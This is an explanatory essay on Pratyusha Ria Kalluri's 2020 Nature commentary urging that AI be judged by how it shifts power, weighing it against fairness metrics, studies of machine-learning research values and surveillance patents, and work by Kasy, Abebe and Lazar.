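# Kalluri's argument that AI should be judged by how it shifts power

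## What Kalluri argued

*Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power* is a one-page commentary by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, an AI researcher who was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. The journal *Nature* published it online on 7 July 2020 and printed it two days later in World View, its column for personal takes on science and society. Kalluri argued that people should ask who gains power from an AI system and who loses it, instead of asking, as they usually did, whether the system was fair or served good ends.

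"Power" can mean "power to", the ability to bring something about, or "power over", the ability to make other people act or submit against their wishes. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, observes that most scholars who write about AI and power mean power over. He measures it by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life A can reach) and its concentration (how many people A has power over). One product can affect both kinds of power. A chatbot may increase someone's power to by helping them draft a decent complaint when they cannot afford a lawyer. The company behind the chatbot also has power over that person, because it decides, with no appeal, which requests the chatbot will refuse. Kalluri was mainly worried about power over, and about data subjects, the people whom an AI system records, classifies or makes decisions about.

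### Fairness as the usual test

A fairness metric is a statistical test of whether a system treats groups of people alike. An analyst takes the system's past decisions, sorts the people by a trait such as race or sex, and compares a number across the groups, often the false positive rate. For a tool that predicts crime, this is the share of non-reoffenders it flags as dangerous. Suppose a court's tool scores 100 Black and 100 white defendants who will not reoffend, and it flags 40 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. The rates are 40% and 20%, so the tool fails the test. Engineers can run the test without settling what justice requires, which is much of its appeal to them.

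The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the field's take-off to a real dispute of this kind. Many US states and localities use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, to help decide bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, although race was not among its inputs. The tool was fair by the measure its makers preferred, predictive parity, because a given score went with the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can have both predictive parity and equal error rates. More fairness metrics followed, and in 2021 one philosopher discussed eleven.

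Fairness researchers had plenty of real harm to study. In 2019 the researcher Joy Buolamwini told the US Congress that audits had found face recognition worked best on white men and worst on women of colour. Fairness researchers also had places to publish. The two leading AI ethics conferences were founded in 2018, according to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022).

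Kalluri had worked on the technical side of this. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, presented at a statistics conference in 2019, Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) studied how to compress people's data into a form that other programs can use without treating protected groups unfairly. They wanted to keep as much information as possible within a limit on unfairness. They showed that earlier methods had in effect given unfairness a weight and traded it off against information. Their new method let the user set the limit directly, and the training procedure worked out the weight. But the "user" is whoever builds or runs the system, perhaps a bank or a police force, and the people in the data have no say in the limit.

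Kalluri's homepage from those years lists a 2018 talk on fairness and ethics in AI and another, with Alvaro Bedoya, on how marginalised communities have long borne the brunt of surveillance. Kalluri used the commentary's central phrase about seven months before the commentary appeared in *Nature*. Kalluri's own list of talks includes "Thoughts on how machine learning shifts power", given at the December 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main gatherings in machine learning. The programme of NeurIPS's *Queer in AI (QAI) Affinity Workshop* (2019) also lists a twenty-minute talk by Kalluri, "The Values of Machine Learning".

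### The argument, step by step

According to a short summary of the commentary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), whose writers plainly agree with it, power relations within the field of AI help to keep the existing social order in place, and people who are already marginalised bear the harm. This is a factual claim that someone could check by looking at what AI papers aim for and who uses their results, and it does not depend on anyone having ill will. In a digest of the commentary that the blog El Dispensador (2020) reposted with a credit to *Nature*, Kalluri says that many researchers think of AI as neutral and often beneficial, marred only by biased data, but argues that "an indifferent field serves the powerful".

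Kalluri then argues that AI could have given data subjects more say over the decisions that systems make about them, but that control instead passes to interests that were already concentrated. This is also a factual claim, but it needs different evidence, because testing it requires comparing who decided before the system was introduced with who decides afterwards. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) cites Kalluri, among others, when describing one way that concentration reinforces itself: the companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and research talent, so they build the best products and their share grows again. This loop explains well why a few companies pull ahead, but it is weaker evidence that data subjects have lost control, since loan officers had plenty of power over applicants before lenders used algorithms.

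In the blog's digest, Kalluri also calls "fair" and "for good" "infinitely spacious words that any AI system can be squeezed into", and the newsletter *Last Week in AI* adds that those in power often set the definitions. The Montreal summary connects this looseness with ethics-washing, a show of ethics that changes little. Whether companies exploit the looseness is a question of fact, separate from what the words mean. Kalluri has good support for the claim that their meaning is loose. Anna Jobin, in *AI reflections in 2020*, recalls a review of 84 AI ethics guidelines that seemed to converge on certain principles but differed over what those principles meant and how to carry them out. Still, a fairness metric has a definite meaning once somebody has chosen it, so whether COMPAS has equal false positive rates is a yes-or-no question. The looseness is in the choice of metric, and "power",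 with its two senses and three dimensions, leaves at least as much room for choice.

Kalluri calls for "AI by and for the people", a field that exposes and criticises systems that concentrate power and builds new ones with the communities they affect. The line beneath the commentary's headline reads "Those who could be exploited by AI should be shaping its projects." This moral conclusion doesn't follow from the factual claims alone. It also requires the premise that the existing order is unjust or that concentrated power is wrong in itself, and a one-page column has little room to defend either. Lazar, who shares much of the concern, notes that power is everywhere and is not necessarily bad. A reader who thinks the present distribution of power is broadly acceptable could grant every factual claim in the commentary and see no reason to change anything.

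### A face-recognition system that passes

In the commentary, as quoted by Last Week in AI, Kalluri wrote that in the hands of exploitative companies or oppressive police, "a more accurate facial recognition system is harmful".

A city's police force runs cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Among people not on the list, the software wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000 who are white and 50 in every 10,000 who are Black. Among people on the list, it finds 80% of those who are white and 60% of those who are Black. Campaigners object, and the supplier retrains the software. It now wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000 unlisted people and finds 95% of listed people, whatever their race, so it passes a fairness test that requires equal error rates.

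Measuring fairness has done good, since 40 fewer out of every 10,000 innocent Black passers-by now risk a wrongful stop. But the police can also find almost anyone they list. Their power over the whole city has grown, especially over Black residents on the list, whose chance of detection rose from 60% to 95%. No resident has gained any say over who goes on the list, how long the force keeps the images, or whether the cameras should be there. How bad this is depends on things error rates don't measure, such as whether the list names violent fugitives or protest organisers, and whether a judge reviews it. Asking about power raises these questions but does not settle them.

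A real case in London comes close. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live face-recognition software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference by gender or ethnicity when the forces set the match threshold at 0.6, on a scale from zero to one, and that both forces reaffirmed their commitment to the technology. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge welcomed the improved accuracy, but pointed out that differences between groups appear at lower thresholds and that more work was needed before the use of such systems was fair, transparent and accountable. Others dispute the Metropolitan Police's account of the result, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation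 on governance*. "No significant difference" is also a weaker finding than "no difference", particularly when false alerts are so rare that there are few to compare.

In June 2026, Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported the expansion and the argument of the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. The fairness test gave the police an answer to the objection about bias but not to the objection about power, though it would be too much to say that the test caused the expansion.

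### A further question, or the one that counts

Readers have taken Kalluri in two ways. On the weak reading, people should ask about power as well as fairness, and perhaps ahead of it. Jobin credits Kalluri with the succinct statement that people should centre "less on fairness", or on "AI for good", and more on how power is distributed, which leaves some room for fairness. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) uses the commentary's title as a working maxim for product teams, partly because "bias" has so many mathematical definitions that engineers may find it unworkable. It recommends measures that shift power towards users, though the user of a hiring tool is the employer, and the applicant is the data subject. The weak reading is easy to accept and to satisfy. A company can ask how its product shifts power, write down an honest answer and release the product unchanged, which would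 still be ethics-washing.

Birhane and colleagues take the strong reading. They cite the commentary for the view that genuine ethical work brings concrete material change to the lives of the most marginalised and shifts power from the most to the least powerful. Abeba Birhane is also Kalluri's co-author on later studies of AI research, so this is a close colleague's reading. The retrained cameras fail their standard, even if they have helped innocent passers-by. However, people's lives can improve materially without any shift in power. Suppose a hospital corrects a program that was missing tumours in its poorest patients. The hospital has as much power over those patients as before, but it would be strange to deny that the correction was genuine ethical work when it left them much better off.

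Kalluri's words fall between the weak and strong readings, closer to the strong one. By writing "Don't ask", Kalluri tells people to drop the question of fairness, which goes further than the weak reading. But Kalluri ends with a call to oppose systems that concentrate power and to build others with the people affected. This does not require all ethical work to transfer power to the least powerful.

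Similar calls from the same years are equally loose. A VentureBeat article argued in late 2019 that AI ethics is about "who wields power" and how AI changes the balance, and Lazar lists eight works from 2018 to 2021 that urge a turn from beneficial or fair AI to the study of power. The best-known slogan is the headline of Hao's (2021) interview with the AI scholar Kate Crawford, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*. Crawford was milder than the headline, hoping for a move away from "just focusing on things like ethical principles". Crawford also defines the subject more broadly than Kalluri, including the minerals and labour that AI systems require and the damage they do to the planet, as well as the people they judge.

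A person can accept Kalluri's complaint about fairness without accepting the rest of the argument. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) also argues that the debate over making algorithms fair misses the point. He says an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so assessing the harm requires looking at the organisation and politics around it. Someone who agrees with him could still choose to measure wrongful arrests or lost benefits rather than shifts in power.

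## Evidence on whom AI research serves

Kalluri's commentary relies on the empirical claim that AI research tends to serve people who are already powerful. Kalluri and colleagues later tested this claim in two large studies. One examined what influential researchers say is good about their work, and the other examined which inventions drew on AI research.

### What influential papers value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined 100 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the most prestigious long-running machine-learning conferences. They chose the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 because highly cited papers show what the field admires and give newcomers examples to imitate.

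Six researchers, with backgrounds ranging from robotics to philosophy and community organising, read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They noted every value upheld in each sentence, meaning any property presented as desirable in machine-learning research. They started from a short list of ethical principles and user rights, drawn partly from Kalluri's 2019 NeurIPS talk, and added values as they found new ones, ending with 59. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm, and they recorded the authors' employers and funders.

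Performance came up in 96% of the papers. Generalization (working well on new data or tasks), building on past work, quantitative evidence and efficiency each came up in more than 80%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. 68% of the papers did not mention any need of society, and another 17% named one without explaining how the work related to it. The remaining 15% gave some justification, including 4% that gave a rigorous one. One paper discussed possible harm and another only mentioned it, though the sample included work on identifying people in images and swapping faces in video.

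Influential researchers wrote mainly for one another, but that doesn't yet show whom their work served, since a faster training method can help a hospital or an advertiser even if its inventors mention neither. The most convincing part of Birhane and colleagues' analysis connects the papers' values to power by examining how the papers defined the qualities they praised. Performance nearly always meant the average share of correct predictions, so a group that makes up 2% of the data accounts for 2% of the score. The papers also took very large datasets for granted, which favours whoever can afford to collect and process them.

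The argument about efficiency is weaker. Only 15% of the papers that treated efficiency as a value called for methods that need few resources, and the team concluded that efficiency mostly helps the biggest organisations grow even bigger. But one sentence they quote describes an image model with 8.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than its best rival, and that model is also cheaper for a university laboratory to run.

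The data on employers and funders bear more directly on the premise. The share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19, and the share with an author at a large technology firm, such as Google or Microsoft, rose from 13% to 47%. The share with any tie to big tech, through an author or funding, rose from 21% to 66%, and the share with a tie to a company of any size rose from 45% to 79%. The study's introduction is worded as though the 21% and 66% figures were shares of the companies involved, but the accompanying figure shows that they are shares of papers.

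Corporate authors were also more common among the most cited papers than in the field as a whole. An earlier count cited in the study put their share of all 2019 papers at 30% for ICML and 35% for NeurIPS. A company that pays for research presumably expects something from it, so these figures support Kalluri's argument. However, 81% of the later papers still had a tie to a university, and an employer does not always choose the research question.

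The team picked the papers for their influence, so the percentages do not describe machine learning as a whole. Pairs of annotators worked on 40 of the papers to check consistency. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.45 for the values in each paper. It was 0.60 for the grades on social need and 0.79 for those on harm, so the 15% and 1% figures are more reliable than the percentages for particular values. All the figures are dated, since the newest papers are from 2019, before today's language models. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* records that NeurIPS first asked authors for a statement of broader impacts in its 2020 call for papers. The 1% would probably be much higher now, if only because authors have had to write these statements.

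In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of sample size by building word-based classifiers for ten values and running them on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer vision and other AI fields again stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Those in human-computer interaction and computational biology wrote more about openness and less about efficiency and novelty, which suggests that AI's priorities are partly a matter of custom and could be different. However, the wording of an abstract does not show who benefited from the work.

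### From vision papers to surveillance patents

In the preprint *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced how research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, is used outside the laboratory. *Nature* published a later version in June 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

They collected the papers that the field's leading conference published between 1990 and 2020 and used an existing database to link more than 19,000 of them to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. A manual check found that over 99% of the database's links were correct and that it contained 78% of the true links.

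The team then closely read 100 papers and 100 patents drawn at random from the years since 2010. According to the *Nature* press release (Nature Asia, 2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The preprint gives 90% for all 200 documents, but its counts add up to 88%. By those counts, 68% of the documents dealt with human bodies or parts of them, usually faces, 17% with places such as homes, offices and streets, and 3% with other traces of people's lives, such as their preferences or location. Only 1% dealt solely with non-human things. The remaining 11% referred vaguely to "images" or "objects", and the team found that "objects" often included people. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the classes.

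The team could not read 40,000 documents this way, so they listed words that had indicated data about people in the documents they had read. They tested each word by inspecting ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. They counted any patent that contained at least one word on the final list as a surveillance patent.

By this measure, according to the preprint, surveillance patents drew on 50% of the patented papers (papers cited by at least one patent) from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s. The data end with papers from 2017, because patents take three or four years to follow the research. The number of papers behind surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,840. Most of that rise came from a general increase in patented papers, from 664 to 2,327, and the rest came from the shift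 towards surveillance.

These percentages leave out every paper that no patent cites. The 79% therefore cannot support the opening claim of 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that the vast majority of computer vision research leads to technology that surveils people.

A bigger difficulty is how broadly Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance. At its most general, their definition covers gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians can qualify alongside one for a police camera. When 404 Media raised the example of self-driving cars, co-author Luca Soldaini replied that the cars still record passers-by without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. This justifies concern about the cars but is a poor reason to group them with police cameras,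 because the braking system protects the people it detects, and any power the police gain depends on who keeps the recordings.

Castro (2023), in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, complains that definitions this broad cover almost any digital device. He was writing for a think tank in answer to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, and criticizing the American Civil Liberties Union's definition, but his objection applies here too. Castro goes too far, though, when he argues that AI is not a surveillance technology because surveillance is not its primary purpose. A tool can greatly increase the power of people who watch others even if most of its buyers use it for something else. In an accompanying comment in *Nature*, Jathan Sadowski sided with the paper and wrote that its map showed "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by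 the military, police and companies.

The breadth of the word list also weakens the claim by Kalluri and colleagues that surveillance is the norm across the field, not the work of a few rogue laboratories. They base this on their finding that surveillance patents drew on the majority of patented papers from 74% of institutions, 83% of nations and 69% of subfields. But if nearly four in five recent patented papers meet the word-list test, most institutions will exceed 50% almost automatically. The ranking of producers is more informative. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT at the top, with the United States ahead of China and Britain among nations. These institutions are rich and well connected, as one would expect from Kalluri's premise, but they also publish a lot of vision research of every kind.

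Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) used a much narrower count and got a very different result. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, they estimated that surveillance papers made up 5.5% of about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and that the share stayed fairly stable. They counted a paper only if its title or abstract referred to one of six tasks, such as face recognition or crowd counting. They left out general-purpose methods and even the phrase "video surveillance", and they call their estimate conservative.

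The two results are compatible. A paper on detecting objects of any kind doesn't count toward Acharya and colleagues' total, but it counts toward Kalluri's if a camera maker cites it in a patent for tracking shoppers. Few vision researchers seem to set out to work on surveillance, though many produce methods that surveillance inventors find useful. This fits the commentary's line about an indifferent field better than the preprint's assertion that authors intended and "fully anticipated" the uses it reports. That assertion may be true of many of the 100 papers the team read. For the thousands they did not read, the evidence of surveillance comes from patents that other people may have written years later.

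A patent also doesn't show that a technology was deployed. Companies patent many things they never build, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. The team looked for signs of who would control the data, sorting documents by whether images stayed with the person they showed or passed to someone else. Papers rarely gave this information and patents gave it only somewhat more often, so the preprint quantifies the kind of data but not who ends up holding it. The study therefore leaves Kalluri's claim that control passes from data subjects to concentrated interests largely untested.

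Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, look more directly at the buyers and sellers, with data up to 2024. They identified 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main vision conferences since 2004, then searched company websites, news and public databases for military or surveillance work. They found it for 44% of the sponsors, and about 30% of those did not disclose it publicly. The 44% counts a conglomerate with one defence product the same as an arms maker. Garcia and Katirai argue that sponsors are in a privileged position to influence research through money, hiring and product displays. But a sponsorship at the European conference in 2020 cost between £5,000 and £17,500, which seems very little for control over a field. Their figures are better evidence that military and surveillance businesses want what vision researchers produce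 than that sponsors influence the research.

### How far others took up the question

Kalluri's complaint was partly about AI ethics, where researchers might be expected to ask about power. Birhane and a different group of colleagues surveyed 526 papers published at the two leading AI ethics conferences from 2018 to 2021. They graded how much each paper engaged with disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. They found that 40% of the papers never mentioned it and another 31% mentioned it without engaging much. The share that never mentioned it fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that engaged substantially rose from 12% to 37%.

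Kalluri's commentary explains little of this decline. The silent share had already fallen to about a third in the 2020 proceedings, and both of that year's conferences met before the commentary appeared in July. The survey also did not grade papers directly on their treatment of power. An author could score well by naming Black women as the victims of an inaccurate system without asking who controlled the system or whether it should exist.

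The team's closer look at research on COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, is more relevant to Kalluri's argument. Many papers used ProPublica's data to make the predictions fairer, and many did not address whether better predictions would leave marginalised groups worse off overall. However, some of the grading depends heavily on the graders' politics. They marked a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office as inadequate because its authors had said too little about racism in the justice system. The project used predictions of re-arrest to prepare social services for the people concerned, and a reader who cares mainly about whether those people got help might mark it quite differently.

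*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* describes the most practical use of the commentary, HEAT (the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit). Its designers wrote it for companies whose products the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, and adopted Kalluri's title as advice for product managers. HEAT takes a team through seven areas of work, from business decisions to complaints after release. At the start, the team has to define the problem, consider whether inequality underlies it, and justify using AI at all, which the Act does not require. HEAT also prompts companies to discuss what they would refuse to do.

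A company that abandoned a harmful product at this stage would have changed its practice in the way Kalluri wanted, but it is unclear whether any has. The designers note that practitioners seldom use AI ethics toolkits, which is why they worked with an industry partner and product managers. They left their account of user testing for a later publication.

Engineers' working definition of fairness seems to have changed less. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 engineering reviews treated fairness as the absence of discrimination in a system's results, and 19 also defined it as a formal, mathematical property. The human-sciences articles stressed history, structural inequality and power relations. The selection rules exaggerate this contrast, because they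 favoured human-sciences articles that examined the social impact of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches. An article by an economist or philosopher defending fairness metrics would have been less likely to be included. The engineering reviews are stronger evidence, because those published as late as 2025 still define fairness much as Kalluri found it in 2020.

Citations are easier to find than changes of this kind. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, an October 2026 paper on cameras that protect privacy, cites the *Nature* study. Kalluri would presumably welcome such a camera, but its inventors may have wanted to build it regardless of the study. In Trinity College Dublin's announcement, Birhane hoped that vision researchers would go further, exercising a right to conscientious objection and cancelling surveillance projects. A list of projects that researchers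 had cancelled or redesigned for this reason would be much better evidence of influence than citations.

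## Whether fairness can do the work of power

The best argument for keeping fairness as a test is that people have used it to get harmful systems changed. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program because of its gender bias. Facebook changed its ad targeting, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan, who lists these cases, thinks the fairness movement has prevented little harm overall, but he calls this kind of accountability a notable achievement. He adds that achieving it took public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

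A fairness metric gives a court or a journalist a number to check. The economist Maximilian Kasy writes in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) that lawyers in the United States often treat a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of discrimination. Automation makes such comparisons easier. Buyl and De Bie point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) that large records of important decisions could let researchers study bias with far more statistical power than before.

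A gap between groups can also reveal a mistake in an algorithm's objective. Kasy describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra help. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of treatment as a stand-in for medical need, and cost also depends on income and insurance. Someone who asked only whether the hospital had gained power over its patients could easily have missed this mistake.

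Companies can also pass fairness tests for show. Firms that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether the software predicts job performance. The video-interview tool Retorio scored the same recording much higher when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Even a lottery would pass a test of equal selection rates. Stricter audits could fix this, but a more basic objection would apply even to a perfect audit.

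### The decision-maker's own measure

Three months after Kalluri's commentary appeared, Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reached a similar criticism by way of economics. They published the paper formally in 2021. Their model has a decision-maker, such as an employer, who makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. W is 1 if the employer hires an applicant and 0 otherwise. M is the applicant's merit, which means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as how much the applicant would add to revenue. Each hire costs c, the wage. The employer tries to maximise

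E[W(M − c)],

where E stands for the average over all applicants. A hire adds M − c to profit and a rejection adds nothing. The employer can't see M in advance, so it predicts M from what it knows about each applicant and hires everyone whose predicted merit is above c.

Let A be the applicant's group. Predictive parity requires that

E[M | W = 1, A = a]

be the same for every group a. In words, the people hired from each group must have equal merit on average, by the employer's own measure. Economists apply the same test to police searches. If officers find drugs in a larger share of the white drivers' cars they search than of the Black drivers' cars, they have probably been searching Black drivers on weaker grounds.

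Suppose that merit is also either 0 or 1, and that the employer predicts it perfectly and maximises profit without other constraints. If hiring someone costs between 0 and 1, the employer hires exactly the people whose merit is 1. Average merit among those hired is then 1 in every group, so the employer passes. This result, Kasy and Abebe's Observation 1, holds even if the employer hires very few people from one group, whatever the reason so few of them count as having merit. An employer can fail only if prejudice, poor measurement or imperfect prediction keeps it from maximising profit.

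The result depends on merit being yes or no, as one of Kasy and Abebe's examples shows. Merit is spread evenly over 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one group and over 1 and 2 in the other. A hire costs 0.7, so an employer with perfect foresight hires everyone whose merit is at least 1. The average merit among those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so the employer fails the test even though it applied the same threshold to everyone. A related test, which compares hiring rates among people of equal merit, doesn't have this problem.

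Perfect prediction is also rare. In the COMPAS data that Kasy and Abebe use, 64% of the Black defendants and 60% of the white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended within two years. Kasy later proved that when merit is yes-or-no, the gaps these tests measure must shrink as profit approaches its maximum, though the guarantee is weak for small groups. Most real employers are far from that maximum, and fairness tests can still detect their mistakes, but passing a test isn't evidence that the objective was good.

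### Three limits of fairness

Kasy and Abebe first object that fairness metrics accept any inequality that merit accounts for, whatever caused the differences in merit. Kasy imagines a company that promotes the staff who will add most to profit. Its software predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her white colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, so neither gets promoted. An economist could testify that there was no bias, because the company was maximising profit as intended.

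The metrics also leave out inequality outside the system. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, an employer receives a subsidy for hiring from a group that is already worse off. The subsidy brings in some people who have no merit by the employer's measure, so parity fails. Abolishing it restores parity but makes the population more unequal, raising the variance of people's outcomes from 3/16 to 1/2. Narayanan describes a similar omission in real hiring. Employers use automated screening mostly for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, so poorer people bear more of its harms. A metric that covers one employer's system cannot capture this.

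Finally, comparing groups can hide inequality within them. In the example with graded merit, a law requiring parity leads the employer to reject everyone in the second group whose merit is 1. Average merit among those hired is now 2 in both groups, but half of the second group has lost jobs, even though hiring them was worth more to the employer than it cost. In a simpler case from Buyl and De Bie, men and women receive good decisions at equal rates, and so do people with lighter and darker skin, but darker-skinned women do worse than lighter-skinned women.

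Kasy and Abebe also applied their argument to the COMPAS data, comparing the real scores with two hypothetical sets. For the first, they subtracted a point from each Black defendant's score and added a point to each white defendant's. For the second, which was perfectly predictive, they gave the top score to everyone who had reoffended and the bottom score to everyone else. The real scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, and the perfectly predictive scores achieve it. But the adjusted scores produce a smaller estimated racial gap in average jail time than the real ones, 12 days compared with 23.5.

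*Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (Abebe and Kasy, 2021) says that inequality between racial groups increases again with perfect scores, but its own figures put the gap at 23 days, slightly smaller than before. Inequality among defendants as a whole does increase sharply. The middle half of jail terms spans 60 days, up from 25. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded history received different scores more or less at random. In slides for a talk, Abebe and Kasy call this assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration." The exercise shows how an algorithm can be fair and still increase inequality, but it is poor evidence about what happens in any real court.

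### Who picks the objective

These three complaints are about equality. Kasy and Abebe treat power separately, asking who sets the objective and who owns the data and the algorithms. They compare owning data and algorithms to owning factories, which brings control as well as income. They urge people to ask "who gets to do the treating" as well as how an algorithm treats different people. This demand is milder than Kalluri's "Don't ask" because it keeps the question about treatment.

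An example that is not from their paper shows why the choice of objective matters. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from the north of a city and 100 from the south. It counts people as qualified if they can work nights at short notice, and hires the 60 northerners and 20 southerners who can. Everyone hired has merit 1, so predictive parity holds. Now suppose it instead counts people as qualified if they pass a practical test of the job, and hires the 40 people from each side who pass. Parity holds again. Predictive parity gives no reason to prefer either result, so whoever picks the measure decides whether southerners get 20 jobs or 40.

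A defender of fairness can reply that other metrics would catch the difference. Under the night-work measure, the southerners' selection rate is a third of the northerners', far below the American 80% threshold. That threshold doesn't depend on merit, so this is a good reply, and it shows Observation 1 does not apply to every fairness metric. But Kasy notes that American law permits such a gap where there is a "business necessity". The argument then returns to whether the job really requires night work, and the employer usually has the most influence over the answer.

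Kasy and Abebe also propose a way to measure whom a set of decisions favours. They suppose that the decision-maker was acting for the good of society, and work out how much each person's gain would have to count for the decisions to be the best ones. They call these amounts implied, or inverse, welfare weights. Let ω be a person's weight, and let Y¹ − Y⁰ be how much better off the job is expected to make that person. Hiring is worthwhile when ω(Y¹ − Y⁰) is greater than c, so the weight must be above c/(Y¹ − Y⁰) for everyone hired and below it for everyone rejected.

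Suppose every job in the example is worth 1 to the person who gets it, and the cost is between 0 and 1. The first result then fits weights of 1 for everyone hired and 0 for everyone rejected, which average 0.6 for northerners and 0.2 for southerners. The employer may never have thought about the welfare of either group, but it acted as if a northerner's gain mattered three times as much as a southerner's. With the practical test, both averages are 0.4.

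The factor of three shouldn't be taken too literally, because decisions only set bounds on the weights. If a hire costs 0.5, weights of 0.6 for everyone hired and 0.4 for everyone rejected fit the first result just as well and give averages of 0.52 and 0.44.

A bigger problem is that Kasy and Abebe offer the weights as a measure of people's "effective social power", but the weights measure who benefits. A generous owner who gave every job to the poorest applicants would give them high weights, but the applicants would have no more say over the hiring than before. To find out who picked the objective, someone would have to examine the company itself, perhaps through the minutes of the meeting where it bought the software.

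### Objections to power as a test

Fairness metrics can miss who chose the objective, but this doesn't prove that "power" is a better test. Whether COMPAS shifted power, for example, depends on which dimension of power people look at. Lazar observes that people could once influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, can now affect thousands of cases by favouring one definition of fairness over another. If what matters is how concentrated power is, the tool has shifted a lot of it. But a defender of the tool could point out that judges can do no more to any one defendant than they could before, and conclude that little has changed.

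People can reduce this looseness by spelling out who can do what. *ACROCPoLis* (Aler Tubella, Coelho Mollo and colleagues, 2023) offers a method for describing a decision process in seven parts, one of which is each participant's power to influence it. In its analysis of COMPAS, ProPublica and Northpointe agree about who was involved, but ProPublica stresses the racism behind the arrest figures, while Northpointe stresses the courts' shortage of resources. Whether a defendant can see or appeal the score is as much a yes-or-no question as whether error rates are equal. But the method is deliberately neutral about which answers are acceptable, so it can't serve as a test by itself.

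A precise measure of power would have the same problem, because a shift of power is not good in itself. If a city let every resident search its face-recognition cameras, power would be spread much more widely, but stalkers could use the cameras to track people. Lazar therefore proposes a standard for justified power. People must use it for good ends, in the right way, and with the authority to do so. The right way includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting them contest decisions. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) adds that authority over a community must come from that community, through democratic procedures.

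Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tracing apps could work properly on most phones only by using a system developed by Apple and Google. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual tracing by health officials. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He objects that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the decision.

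Fairness is still part of this standard, since a system that fails to treat like cases alike exercises power in the wrong way. But the standard also changes Kalluri's question from how AI shifts power to whether anyone can justify the resulting power. Someone who cares only about people's welfare may not see why authority matters when the results are good. Lazar answers that people have reason to complain about living under another person's power even when that person is kind. He allows that the good done might override the complaint, but this leaves open how much good is enough.

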